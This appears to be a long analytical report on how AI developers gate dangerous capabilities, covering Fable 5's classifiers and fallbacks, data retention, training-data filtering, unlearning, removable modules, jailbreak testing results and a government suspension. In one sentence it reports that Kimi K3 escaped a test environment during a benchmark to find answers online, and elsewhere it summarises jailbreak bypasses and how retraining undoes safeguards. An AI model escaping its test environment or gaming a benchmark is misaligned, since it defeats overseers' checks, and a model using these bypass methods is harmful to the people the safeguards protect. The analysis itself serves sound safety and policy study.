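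The weapons filter on Sonnet 4.5 came fairly close to that, at least on ordinary traffic. Its 0.05% flag rate amounts to 500 flags per million requests. If 100 of the million were malicious, as in the example, at least 400 of the flags would be false. The filter covered a narrow subject that few people ask about. Fable's filters cover most of biology and much of cybersecurity, with a wide margin, so they were bound to flag more.

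A filter can be worth using even when a high proportion of its flags are false. In the example, it inconveniences 202 harmless users for each malicious request it stops. That could be worthwhile if the request would have led to an attack on a hospital, but it wouldn't be if the attacker could just use another model.

The best argument for fallback is that a wrongly flagged user is less inconvenienced by a weaker answer than by a refusal. Suppose a refusal causes 10 units of inconvenience and a weaker answer causes 1. If the filter wrongly flags about 202 harmless requests for each malicious one it stops, refusals cause about 2,020 units of inconvenience and fallback causes about 202. A developer that uses fallback can therefore tolerate ten times as many false flags for the same total inconvenience.

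Falling back to a weaker model is safe only if that model can't do the dangerous task. By August, Opus 5 had replaced Opus 4.8 as the fallback for Fable's blocked biology requests. Anthropic judged that Opus 5 had less biological ability than Fable and couldn't help a malicious user as much. Anthropic will have to repeat that judgment whenever it upgrades the fallback, because a better Opus gives better answers to harmless and malicious users alike.

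### What users lost at launch

*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that fewer than 5% of sessions at launch involved a fallback to a weaker model. But it also reports that even Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI cofounder who had joined Anthropic the month before, thought Fable's safeguards were "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

The effect on offensive cybersecurity was close to total. One of Anthropic's tests, ExploitBench, asks a model to build exploits for 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Fable's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts. They took an average of 27 turns to do so, out of a maximum of 300, which suggests that the filter often needs to see some of the work before it acts. Because Fable falls back to Opus 4.8 on such work, Anthropic didn't publish separate cybersecurity scores for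 it. The difference between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 is therefore a fair estimate of what Fable's users lose:

| Task | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a full working exploit for the Firefox browser | 88.4% | 8.8% |
| ExploitBench (average share of the steps towards an exploit) | 78% | 40% |
| Finding a flaw that causes a memory-safety crash in open-source software, without clues | 80.0% | 61.5% |
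| Reproducing a known flaw from a description | 83.8% | 78.1% |

The loss is huge for writing exploits and small for reproducing known flaws. A capability gate should produce roughly this pattern, since exploits are what Anthropic most wants to withhold. But these tests all measure offensive skill and include no ordinary work, such as debugging an online shop, so they can't be used to estimate how much false positives would harm legitimate users.

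Anthropic launched Fable with almost all biology requests blocked, because harmful and useful research can involve the same steps. For example, making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research in which scientists isolated toxic parts of snake venom. Biologists lost far more from the block than the people Anthropic was worried about did. The filter also caught everyday questions about lab results and symptoms.

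Anthropic's own results suggest what biologists were missing. The company reported that Mythos 5 helped its protein designers do parts of drug design about ten times faster, and that nine of 14 protein targets yielded strong drug candidates. An August update greatly reduced the number of biology requests that fell back to Opus 5, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went there. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

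The broad block left biologists using Opus no worse off than before Fable existed, while letting other users, such as accountants, benefit from Fable. If the realistic alternative was to delay Fable for everybody, the block was a reasonable way to start. It is harder to defend once Anthropic has had time to build something more precise, especially since Anthropic cites drug development as one of the benefits of releasing such models.

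### Keeping business customers' data for 30 days

A filter that judges one conversation at a time can miss an attack spread over many. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker submits hundreds of slight variations of a prompt to see whether any gets through. Espionage and extortion campaigns may also look suspicious only when someone compares many requests. Anthropic therefore decided to store all prompts and answers from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days.

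This changed nothing for people on consumer plans, whose conversations Anthropic already stored. It affected businesses that had arranged for zero data retention, under which Anthropic doesn't keep their prompts and answers. Anthropic promised not to train models on the stored data. By default its staff can't read the data, but a small group of approved reviewers can see a conversation if, for example, an automated system flags it. A log that the reviewers can't alter records each viewing. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless it has flagged the content or must keep it by law.

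The stored data can also help innocent users. A single flag is weak evidence, as the base-rate example shows, but the surrounding requests may make clear that the person was repairing their own software. Anthropic said it would use the data both to detect attacks and to find and reduce false positives.

Many regulated businesses still found the rule hard to accept. Some must strictly control who sees privileged legal documents or drug safety reports, and adding another company that stores such data can mean notifying every customer and changing contracts. The gate places this burden even on businesses that never ask a dangerous question, so a bank that wants Fable to summarise loan agreements has to accept the same monitoring as a security firm.

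In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was testing Private Safety Processing, a system meant to detect misuse across related interactions without OpenAI retaining customers' data. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that the system would send OpenAI only a narrowly defined safety signal.

Anthropic followed in September with a plan called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that businesses will be able to keep the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Automated systems run by Anthropic will analyse a rolling window of that data for signs of serious misuse or stolen passwords and send any warnings to the customer, without Anthropic employees having to review anything.

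This change is narrower than the CX Today headline *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* implies. The article called it a reversal, less than three months after the original rule. In November, Anthropic's *Covered Models* still listed 30 days as the default minimum for every Fable and Mythos model, including the 5.2 versions. Eligible customers could use Fable without retention for their own internal applications, but only temporarily, until the new system reached them.

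The plan is a good defense against stolen passwords, because a bank has a strong reason to act if a thief is using its account. It is weaker if the customer is misusing the model, since the warnings go to the customer. The filters that run during a conversation will still apply, so the customer wouldn't have an ungated model. But Anthropic would be relying more on those filters, and the reason it gave for storing data was that they can't detect everything.

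### The hidden limits on AI research

One of Fable's original safeguards was designed to weaken the model's answers without notifying the user. It took effect when it detected work on frontier AI development, such as building the systems that train large language models. Goldman reported that a paragraph in the 319-page system card disclosed the safeguard and described it as "not visible to the user". Anthropic estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

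Anthropic worried about helping other developers build powerful AI systems without safeguards as strong as its own. Its terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but the developers it worried about most were the most likely to ignore the terms. The safeguard was supposed to affect only a narrow set of tasks, including AI chip design, and leave most AI research unaffected.

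A reasonable argument for keeping such a filter hidden is that a visible fallback shows people which requests trigger it, so they can keep rewording a request until the notice stops appearing. If they don't know when they have triggered it, the developer may be able to make the filter narrower and affect fewer harmless users. When Anthropic gave up the hidden version, it warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

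The argument against secretly weakening answers is stronger. Users who see that Opus answered can rephrase or try a different company's model, but users who get a secretly weakened answer may build on it, and if most flags are false, most of those users will have done nothing wrong. Secret weakening also affects people whose requests weren't flagged. A rate of 0.03% is only 300 requests in a million, but any AI researcher who gets a poor answer has to wonder whether it is one of the 300. Researchers who compare models would have particular trouble, because they couldn't tell a real weakness from a deliberate one.

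The policy drew fierce criticism, including from people who usually side with Anthropic on safety. The research firm SemiAnalysis and others called it "secret sabotage", according to The News International's *Anthropic explains why Claude Fable 5's safety guardrails were invisible* (2026). Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, found it appalling to lose access to leading models "in an under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on science and technology, thought the policy gave a large boost to the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Anthropic apologised, said it had made the wrong tradeoff, and made the safeguard a visible fallback like the others.

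That addressed the secrecy but not the restriction. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, worried that researchers using AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease would run into the limits when their work turned to AI itself. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic was keeping its best model for its own frontier research while limiting everyone else's. On this view, the frontier keeps advancing and the imbalance of power grows.

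Howard's objection applies equally to a visible fallback. It is also harder to answer than complaints about the cybersecurity and biology filters. Anthropic gains little commercially by turning away a virologist, but it competes directly with the developers this safeguard is meant to slow down. Anthropic may well be sincere about the danger, but it is deciding how much help its rivals should get.

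## Leaving the capability out of the model's weights

Developers can also gate a capability by releasing a model that lacks it. A jailbreak then unlocks little, and downloaded copies of the model lack the capability too. Unlike a filter, this gate can therefore still work after an open-weight release, but only until someone teaches the model the missing capability.

A developer can leave a dangerous capability out of a model's weights by removing dangerous material from the training data, by erasing knowledge from a finished model, or by confining the knowledge to a part of the model that the developer can later delete. The model should be weak in the gated area and strong everywhere else, and the missing capability should be hard to restore. Making it hard to restore has proved the most difficult of these goals.

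### Filtering the training data

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection. If the collection contains little about dangerous pathogens, the model should know little about them. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this on models with 6.9 billion parameters, trained from scratch. Software searched every document for terms on a biology list and flagged fewer than 10% of them. The researchers left out all the flagged documents for most of the training. In a shorter final stage, they trained one version of the model on data that included the flagged documents a small classifier had labeled harmless. The filtering took less than 1% as much computing as the training.

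The researchers tested the filtered models with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of facts that relate to biological weapons but are harmless in themselves. The test was easy to game, since always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and added a harder format in which the model rates each answer separately. In that format the filtered models did no better than chance, and their scores on other subjects didn't fall. This shows that the models lacked the facts, but it is weaker evidence about whether they could help someone in a laboratory, because that takes more than facts.

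The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models further on biology text. The filtered models substantially resisted this through 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, over ten times as much training as models that relied on safeguards added after pretraining withstood.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that the training steps needed to undo the safeguard would cost less than $100 in computing. The estimate assumes that the attacker has a suitable dataset, and some attackers wouldn't have one or wouldn't know how to retrain a language model. It also applies to a small model, and retraining a leading one would cost more. Even so, anyone able to plan a biological attack could probably find $100, so the protection comes mostly from the data and skill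 that retraining requires.

Another weakness of filtering is that a model can still use facts it never learned if they are in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on biology abstracts, and the filtered models answered well when given the relevant abstract with each question. The researchers point out that a person who can find the right document gets limited uplift from a model that reads it. That is true for looking up a fact, but less so for a novice who has found a difficult paper and needs it explained.

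A model trained without dangerous material may still be able to use that material if a search retrieves it. On a hosted service, a developer could take advantage of this by filtering the material out of the training data, keeping it in a separate database, and letting the model search that database only when working for a trusted user. Everyone would use the same weights, and jailbreaking the model would not give other users access to the database.

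### Erasing knowledge after training

Filtering has to happen before a very expensive training run. Unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a finished model, is much cheaper, and a developer can apply it after discovering that a model is dangerous. One such method, circuit breaking, retrains the model so that harmful subjects disrupt its internal processing but ordinary subjects do not. On the multiple-choice questions, circuit breaking did slightly better than filtering. It also stopped models from using biology abstracts in the prompt, which filtering could not do.

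But unlearning rarely lasts. When O'Brien and colleagues trained their circuit-broken models on ordinary encyclopedia text, the safeguard quickly stopped working, although the text had nothing to do with biological weapons. A company that adapts an open model to its own documents could therefore remove the protection by accident. The filtered models didn't regain any biology knowledge from the same training. The results probably differ because unlearning leaves most of the knowledge in the weights and only hinders its use, so a little further training makes it usable again.

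Filtering and circuit breaking together held up better than either alone. No combination withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the relevant text. The researchers also tried teaching the models false biology, using papers that another AI model had rewritten with errors. They found no convincing evidence that this improved on filtering, and the false papers often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that even wrong biology text made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

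### Confining the knowledge to a removable module

Filtering also gives a model one fixed set of abilities. A developer that wants one version for a vetted virology laboratory and another for the public has to train two models, which Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls prohibitively expensive for frontier models. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, July 2026) describes a method, Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules (GRAM), that produces both versions from a single training run. Most of the researchers work at AE Studio, which collaborated with Anthropic.

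A language model is a stack of layers, and each layer contains a block of artificial neurons that transforms the numbers passing through it. GRAM keeps this block as the core and adds a small module beside it for each dual-use subject. The output of the enlarged block is

h_out = E_1(h_in) + m_2 × E_2(h_in) + … + m_N × E_N(h_in)

Here h_in stands for the numbers coming in, E_1 is the core, and E_2 to E_N are the modules. Each m is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off. Training then works as follows:

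1. The developer labels the training text as general or as belonging to one of the dual-use subjects.
2. On general text, the core learns in the usual way. Now and then the software also switches on a random module, so that the core gets used to working with or without one.
3. On virology text, the core and the virology module make a prediction together. The software then works out how to adjust the weights to reduce the error (engineers call these adjustments gradients). It always adjusts the virology module, but adjusts the core only some of the time. The other modules stay off and learn nothing.
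4. After training, the developer turns off or deletes the modules that a given user shouldn't have.

Anthropic describes the general-purpose weights as frozen in step 3, while the model learns from dual-use text, but in the main experiment the software froze them only about half the time. This is a compromise, because letting these weights learn more from virology text makes the model better at virology but leaves more of that knowledge in place after the module is removed.

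Deleting the virology module leaves a model that performs much as if it had never trained on the virology papers. On a hosted service, the developer can keep the module and switch it on for approved users. For an open-weight release, the developer can delete the module before publishing the weights.

Roland and colleagues first tried GRAM on children's stories, making the model forget chosen topics such as aliens. They then trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp. Lisp, an uncommon programming language, stood in for specialised code. Each of the four modules can be on or off, so one training run gives 16 possible versions of the model.

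They scored each version with a compute ratio, which compares it with an ordinary model that trained on everything. A ratio of 1 means that the version predicts text on a subject as well as the ordinary model does. A ratio of 0.5 means that it does only as well as the ordinary model did halfway through training. The table gives averages over five versions, one with no dual-use subjects and four with one each:

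| Method | General text | Subjects kept | Subjects removed | Removed subjects after an attacker retrains the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering (five separate models) | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Filtering plus adapters | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Unlearning | 0.89 | 1.01 | 0.46 | 0.91 |

GRAM removed knowledge of the subjects almost as well as filtering, with a fifth of the training compute. Unlearning looked best until the attacker retrained the model, which restored most of that knowledge.

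Adapters are a simpler alternative to GRAM. The developer trains one model on filtered data, then trains a small add-on for each dual-use subject. The adapters did about as well as GRAM in the main test, so a developer might reasonably prefer them. But they worked badly together. With all four switched on, the model's virology score was 0.78, compared with 0.95 for GRAM.

GRAM also works better than filtering when labels are missing. When the researchers removed the labels from half the training data, the score on removed subjects rose to 0.85 for filtering but only to 0.60 for GRAM. If a filter misses a virology paper, the paper ends up in the general data and the whole model learns from it. GRAM switches on every module for unlabelled text, and the module that already specialises in virology seems to absorb most of what the model learns from the paper. This advantage may matter more in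 practice than the savings, because nobody can label trillions of words perfectly.

The researchers repeated the comparison at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The ratio for removed subjects fell from 0.70 to 0.42 with GRAM and from 0.67 to 0.42 with filtering, so deleting a module left the larger models with a smaller share of what they would otherwise have learned. Retraining also restored less in the larger models. It fully restored the GRAM model at 50 million parameters, but at 5 billion the ratio reached only 0.45.

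These encouraging trends probably overstate the protection. The attacker in these tests had about half a million tokens of text at every model size, while the models' own training data kept growing. O'Brien and colleagues had given their attacker about 600 times as much text. The ratio also compares each model with an ordinary model of the same size, but what a malicious user can do depends on the model's absolute ability. Roland and colleagues note that the bigger models were still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones.

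Nobody knows yet whether GRAM works for a frontier model, which is far larger and goes through much more training after learning to predict text. That later training might strengthen or weaken the separation. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any Claude model and is not sure it ever will.

### Why hacking skill comes back through coding

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot tried leaving hacking skills out of a much larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has open weights and nearly 3 trillion parameters. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data before publishing the weights. On the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version without these cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3,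 had solved 33.3%.

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but undid only about a sixth of its improvement over Kimi K3. The model can still exploit about four out of five recent flaws, so the cuts did not remove the capability.

Part of the explanation is that Moonshot started late. Its launch post on the Kimi website describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with much more training on top, so the company didn't redo the original pretraining. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot found the model's hacking skill had grown steadily as this later training expanded. Moonshot traced the growth to security material in the general training text and to security exercises among the tasks the model practised. It removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

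General coding tasks teach much of what a hacker needs. To fix a bug, a programmer has to read unfamiliar code, work out what goes wrong and test that explanation by running the code. Someone writing an exploit does nearly the same things, then uses the bug instead of fixing it. Long practice tasks also teach a model to keep trying when its first approach fails. In August, while it was supposed to be solving a benchmark, Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment to find the answers online.

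Moonshot's test probably understates how much the cuts would hinder some real attacks. The model gets the program's source code, a short hint about the flaw, and three attempts. As with the biology questions that came with an abstract, the prompt already supplies much of the missing knowledge. That knowledge might matter more to an attacker who has to find an unknown flaw without a hint.

Kimi K3 is a partial counterexample. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that K3 was much worse than leading American models at cyber exploits, and suggested that distillation might be the reason. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had accused Moonshot of training K3 on answers from Anthropic's Fable. If that is true, Fable's filters would have kept exploits out of the answers Moonshot copied. So a model can be good at many things and still fairly poor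 at hacking. But K3's weakness disappeared in the next round of training, and the model gained much of the skill even after Moonshot had removed the security material.

Moonshot doesn't seem to have expected the cuts to make the model harmless. According to Maier, its stated aim was to avoid extending what attackers can do with open weights, and it said K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. It also argued that open access helps defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review. The aim is sensible, since the harm from a release depends on what it adds to attackers' existing abilities. By the same reasoning, the cuts may have prevented little harm, because according to Moonshot's figures, a rival open model, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7% on the same test, above the released Kimi model.

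### Is biology easier to separate?

Results from GRAM allow a rough comparison of how easily different subjects can be removed. Roland and colleagues report that with only the virology module on, the 800-million-parameter model scored 0.07 on Lisp, 0.65 on nuclear physics and 0.76 on cybersecurity. Their averages imply about 0.7 for virology when its own module is off, if a removed subject scores much the same whichever other modules are on. By this measure, virology is hardly easier to remove than cybersecurity. But the score reflects how well the model predicts the wording of research papers, and papers on both subjects are mostly ordinary scientific English, whereas Lisp has an unusual syntax that a model can't learn from anything else.

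There are better reasons to expect dangerous biological knowledge to be easier than hacking to separate from a model's other abilities. A capable programmer can often work out an exploit by studying the program, but nobody can work out how a particular virus behaves without experiments or someone else's results. Biological data are also easier to sort. Databases of DNA and proteins record which organism each sequence came from, so a developer can leave out a whole group of viruses. Code has no similar label to show whether it would teach a model hacking or debugging.

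The developers of Evo 2, an open-weight model of DNA, made use of this. They trained it on about 9 trillion base pairs, the letters of the genetic code, from all the main branches of life. But they left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. The omission weakened the model's predictions about human viruses, as the commentary *The time window before biological AI spreads* notes.

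Maiwald and colleagues measured the effect more carefully in protein models, training matching versions with and without viral proteins at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. They had the models rank mutations by their effects and compared the rankings with laboratory results. As the models grew, the filtered ones improved only about 36% as much as the unfiltered ones on viral proteins, though with a wide margin of error, and 99% as much on other proteins. This separation is much cleaner than the one Moonshot achieved with hacking, but it was uneven. Retroviruses accounted for most of the loss, and some other virus families showed almost none.

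However, further training on the missing proteins restored nearly all the lost performance for about $80 of computing at most, with a small loss on other proteins. The cost was very low for the smallest model and rose with model size.

The results for Evo 2 were more mixed. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, trained it further on viral DNA and tested its predictions about mutations in human viruses. On a scale from 0 (no agreement with experiments) to 1 (perfect agreement), its score rose from 0.034 to 0.164. The new score was still weak, but close to that of a protein model whose developers had not filtered out such viruses. In a separate test, Evo 2 quickly learned to model viruses closely related to those in its new training data, but made little or no progress on more distant ones. The researchers also extracted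 some useful information about human viruses from the released weights without retraining the model.

Biology seems easier to leave out than hacking, at least for models that work directly on DNA or proteins. This is less clear for general models like Claude, which need to understand ordinary biology to help a doctor. Anthropic warns that some dual-use knowledge may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly. Even when the separation is clean, that doesn't make the missing knowledge harder to put back.

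Anyone who can retrain a model and has the right data can undo this kind of gate, and could then post the retrained weights for everyone else. Until someone does, the gate still stops people who lack those skills. It may also hinder legitimate researchers less than a filter on a hosted model does. For example, a virology laboratory that wants Evo 2 to handle the viruses it studies can train the model on them without asking for permission.

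## How well the filters hold against deliberate bypass

Fable still has the skills that its filters block, so anyone who gets past the filters can use those skills. When Fable 5 came out, SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* quoted Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks, who called such protections "speed bumps rather than barricades". Maor expected them to slow most attackers but not to stop those with the time and money to keep trying. The test results mostly support his view, though some developers' filters slow attackers far more than others do.

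### What testers found before launch

Anthropic had outsiders attack Fable's cybersecurity filters for more than 1,000 hours through a bug bounty, a scheme that rewards people for reporting weaknesses. Nobody found a universal jailbreak. Other groups tested the filters too, some of them on Opus 4.8 fitted with Fable's safeguards. SC Media collected the results:

| Tester | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
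| Public bug bounty | About 100,000 attempts | Two jailbreaks, each for a single fairly simple task |
| Private bug bounty | 2,000 submissions | None |
| 10a Labs (on Opus 4.8) | 20 hours | Failed to get ransomware |
| Trajectory Labs (on Opus 4.8, with an earlier version of the safeguards) | Five days | Exploited one Firefox flaw |
| Unnamed partner | 30 publicly known jailbreaks | No harmful answers to single requests |
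| UK AI Security Institute | About two days | Partial progress towards a universal jailbreak |

The bounty's 1,000 hours without a universal jailbreak don't rule out that ten people working full time would find one in about a week. If testers find such jailbreaks at a steady average rate of r per hour, the chance of finding none in 1,000 hours is e^(−1000r). That chance is still 5% when r is 0.003, or one jailbreak every 333 hours, which is about a week's work for ten people.

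An attacker's skill probably matters more than the hours spent. The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests frontier models, got past Fable's filters within a few hours on single requests about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two days, it could also get Fable to take several harmful steps in a row with software tools, though it never completed a long attack. The institute called these interim results from a compressed testing period. It also warned against comparing Fable with other models by how long the bypasses took, because it had to adapt its methods to long tasks.

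Anthropic also ran its own automated attacker, which had up to 400 turns per task and could start again after a block. The attacker succeeded in 5.4% of attempts on Fable and 56.6% on Opus 4.8. Most of the tasks were simple, and Anthropic had seen no successful jailbreaks of its production system on more realistic ones. In its system card, Anthropic describes breaking the cybersecurity safeguards as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". That seems fair for a long attack, but a few hours of expert work was enough to get a single answer.

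### How other models compare

Computer Weekly reported that the AI Security Institute had managed to bypass every system it tested, but that the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours over a few generations of models. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that, for some kinds of request, one model took 40 times as much effort to break as another.

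In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Davies reported that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. Requests about biological misuse took 5 hours to unlock, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful requests. More capable models were hardly any harder to jailbreak, with capability accounting for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. Davies attributed the improvement to engineering work on safeguards. If so, a developer can't expect its next model to be more secure just because it is more capable.

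In February 2026 the AI Security Institute introduced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If a program can search for jailbreaks, figures for how many hours a person needs to find one could soon be out of date. The institute's public findings on Fable 5's safeguards are still interim, as its list of red-team publications to 23 November 2026 has no later report on them.

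In July, the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI published an independent comparison of four leading models, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). FAR.AI attacked the models with the same automated toolkit and several hundred thousand prompts, then estimated what it would cost an attacker to find a universal jailbreak. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject such as cybersecurity. Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, and FAR.AI estimated that finding a universal jailbreak for either would cost more than $14,000. Universal jailbreaks for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5 each cost under $300. For Grok, an attack that worked in every subject cost $58, and one for cybersecurity alone cost $24.

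These are estimates for an unskilled attacker who relies on the toolkit. For some models, an expert's help increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. FAR.AI also held back some of its attacks, so a model that passed may have weaknesses the test didn't cover. $14,000 is also a small expense for a ransomware gang, though a large one for a teenager.

FAR.AI argues that an attacker whom one model refuses will try the others, so the weakest model determines how secure everyone is. This is true only for tasks the weakest model can do. Someone who jailbreaks Grok gets Grok's hacking skill, and if Fable is much better at hacking, its filter still keeps that extra skill from the attacker. Even if Anthropic improves its own filter, a badly defended rival lowers s, the share of harm in the earlier formula that couldn't happen by other means, and lowers it more the more capable the rival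 is.

### Nineteen days without Fable

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Within days, researchers at Amazon bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The US government learned of the researchers' report.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, the government sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to cut off every foreign national's access to both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objects that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the government had described the evidence only verbally. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality on the spot, so it shut off both models for everyone.

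*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the order the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model. It adds that the order could affect a company whose staff never opened Claude. A sales tool or coding program might send requests to Fable automatically, and a foreign employee using that tool in an American office could count as an export.

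On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to a set of US organisations. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, put their number at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. Mythos had fewer safeguards than Fable but came back first, presumably because the government knew who would use it. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned on 1 July.

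### Was the bypass dangerous?

The government feared that hostile actors would jailbreak the models and use them in attacks. Anthropic had itself given reason to worry by saying that Mythos 5 could find and exploit vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled people, and that only the safeguards made it safe for general use. Three days after launch, officials knew that someone had got past those safeguards. They couldn't be sure the bypass would stay minor, and the AI Security Institute had needed only about two days to extend its own bypass from single answers to several steps. Suspending a hosted model is also easy to reverse, unlike a successful attack on a bank.

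Anthropic replied that the bypass had given the researchers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. In its June statement, it described the flaws it had seen as minor and already known. It then reviewed the report with Amazon and the government and ran the same tasks on other models. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, among others, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried could write the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models. The company argued that a general rule of recalling products over such findings would stop nearly all new releases by every developer. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a legal process with clear, public standards.

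Anthropic has the stronger argument, though it has a stake in the outcome and chose the comparison itself. One weakness of such comparisons is that a tester who knows a flaw exists can keep trying until a weaker model finds it. That matters less here because the flaws were simple and every model managed the exploit. The directive also fit the danger poorly, since an American criminal could have used the same bypass, and a foreign engineer at a company that defends power stations lost access along with everyone else. The government's strongest point is that it had to decide before anyone had done the comparison, but that would justify a pause of a few days better than one of nearly three weeks.

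To restore access to Fable, Anthropic trained a new classifier with the government's help. It blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, and in the remaining cases the answer may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. That figure applies only to this technique and can't be used to predict how well the classifier would block others. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the Commerce Department, tested the safeguards from before and after the change. According to Anthropic, the center's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". That assessment includes the earlier filter, whose bypass had led the same department to impose the controls.

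The new classifier probably prevented very little harm, because it sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8, one of the models that had found the same flaws and written the same exploit. It also flagged harmless coding and debugging more often. Apart from restoring everyone's access to the rest of Fable, it did too little good to justify the disruption to legitimate users.

In September, Anthropic reversed part of the restriction by letting any user search source code for vulnerabilities with Fable 5.1, as they already could with Opus 5. Finding vulnerabilities was most of what the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to do in June. Anthropic widened the safety margin elsewhere because Fable 5.1 was better at hacking.

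Another public claim of a jailbreak in June led to much the same disagreement. Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* that the restriction on cyberattacks "was bypassed within days". Anthropic examined the examples a researcher had shared and told SecurityWeek that Fable hadn't produced some of them and that the others contained only general information from public sources. A wider review of recent use found no sign that anyone had obtained truly dangerous material. Schneier and Anthropic could both be right, since a person can get past a filter without getting anything valuable.

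### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

Developers and governments had no agreed way to say how bad a jailbreak was, and Anthropic blamed some of the trouble in June on this. In July it published a draft scale for cybersecurity, on which it had worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), where CJS stands for Cyber Jailbreak Severity. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak gets a score on four axes:

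| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other tools can do the same | Expert-level results, or a big speed-up for experts |
| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack it works on | One vulnerability | Many different attacks |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much work it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
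| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could learn of it | Months of specialist work, with the details kept secret | Already public |

A jailbreak can score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponisation, or the reverse, because the first concerns skill in hacking and the second concerns skill in using language models. Capability gain is lower if the model produces many results and only an expert could pick out the ones that work, because the attacker still needs that expertise.

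Anthropic adds up the four scores to get a provisional level. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is. Reviewers can raise the provisional level but not lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak reveals a serious new flaw in widely used software, if the developer has no quick way to fix it, or if an attacker could combine it with another jailbreak.

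The date alone can change a jailbreak's level. A jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell, the logging flaw from Anthropic's earlier example, in December 2021 would rate above CJS-0, but one that did the same today would be CJS-0 because its capability gain would be zero. By these rules, the Amazon bypass would also be CJS-0 if Anthropic's comparison with other models was right.

### Who sets the baseline?

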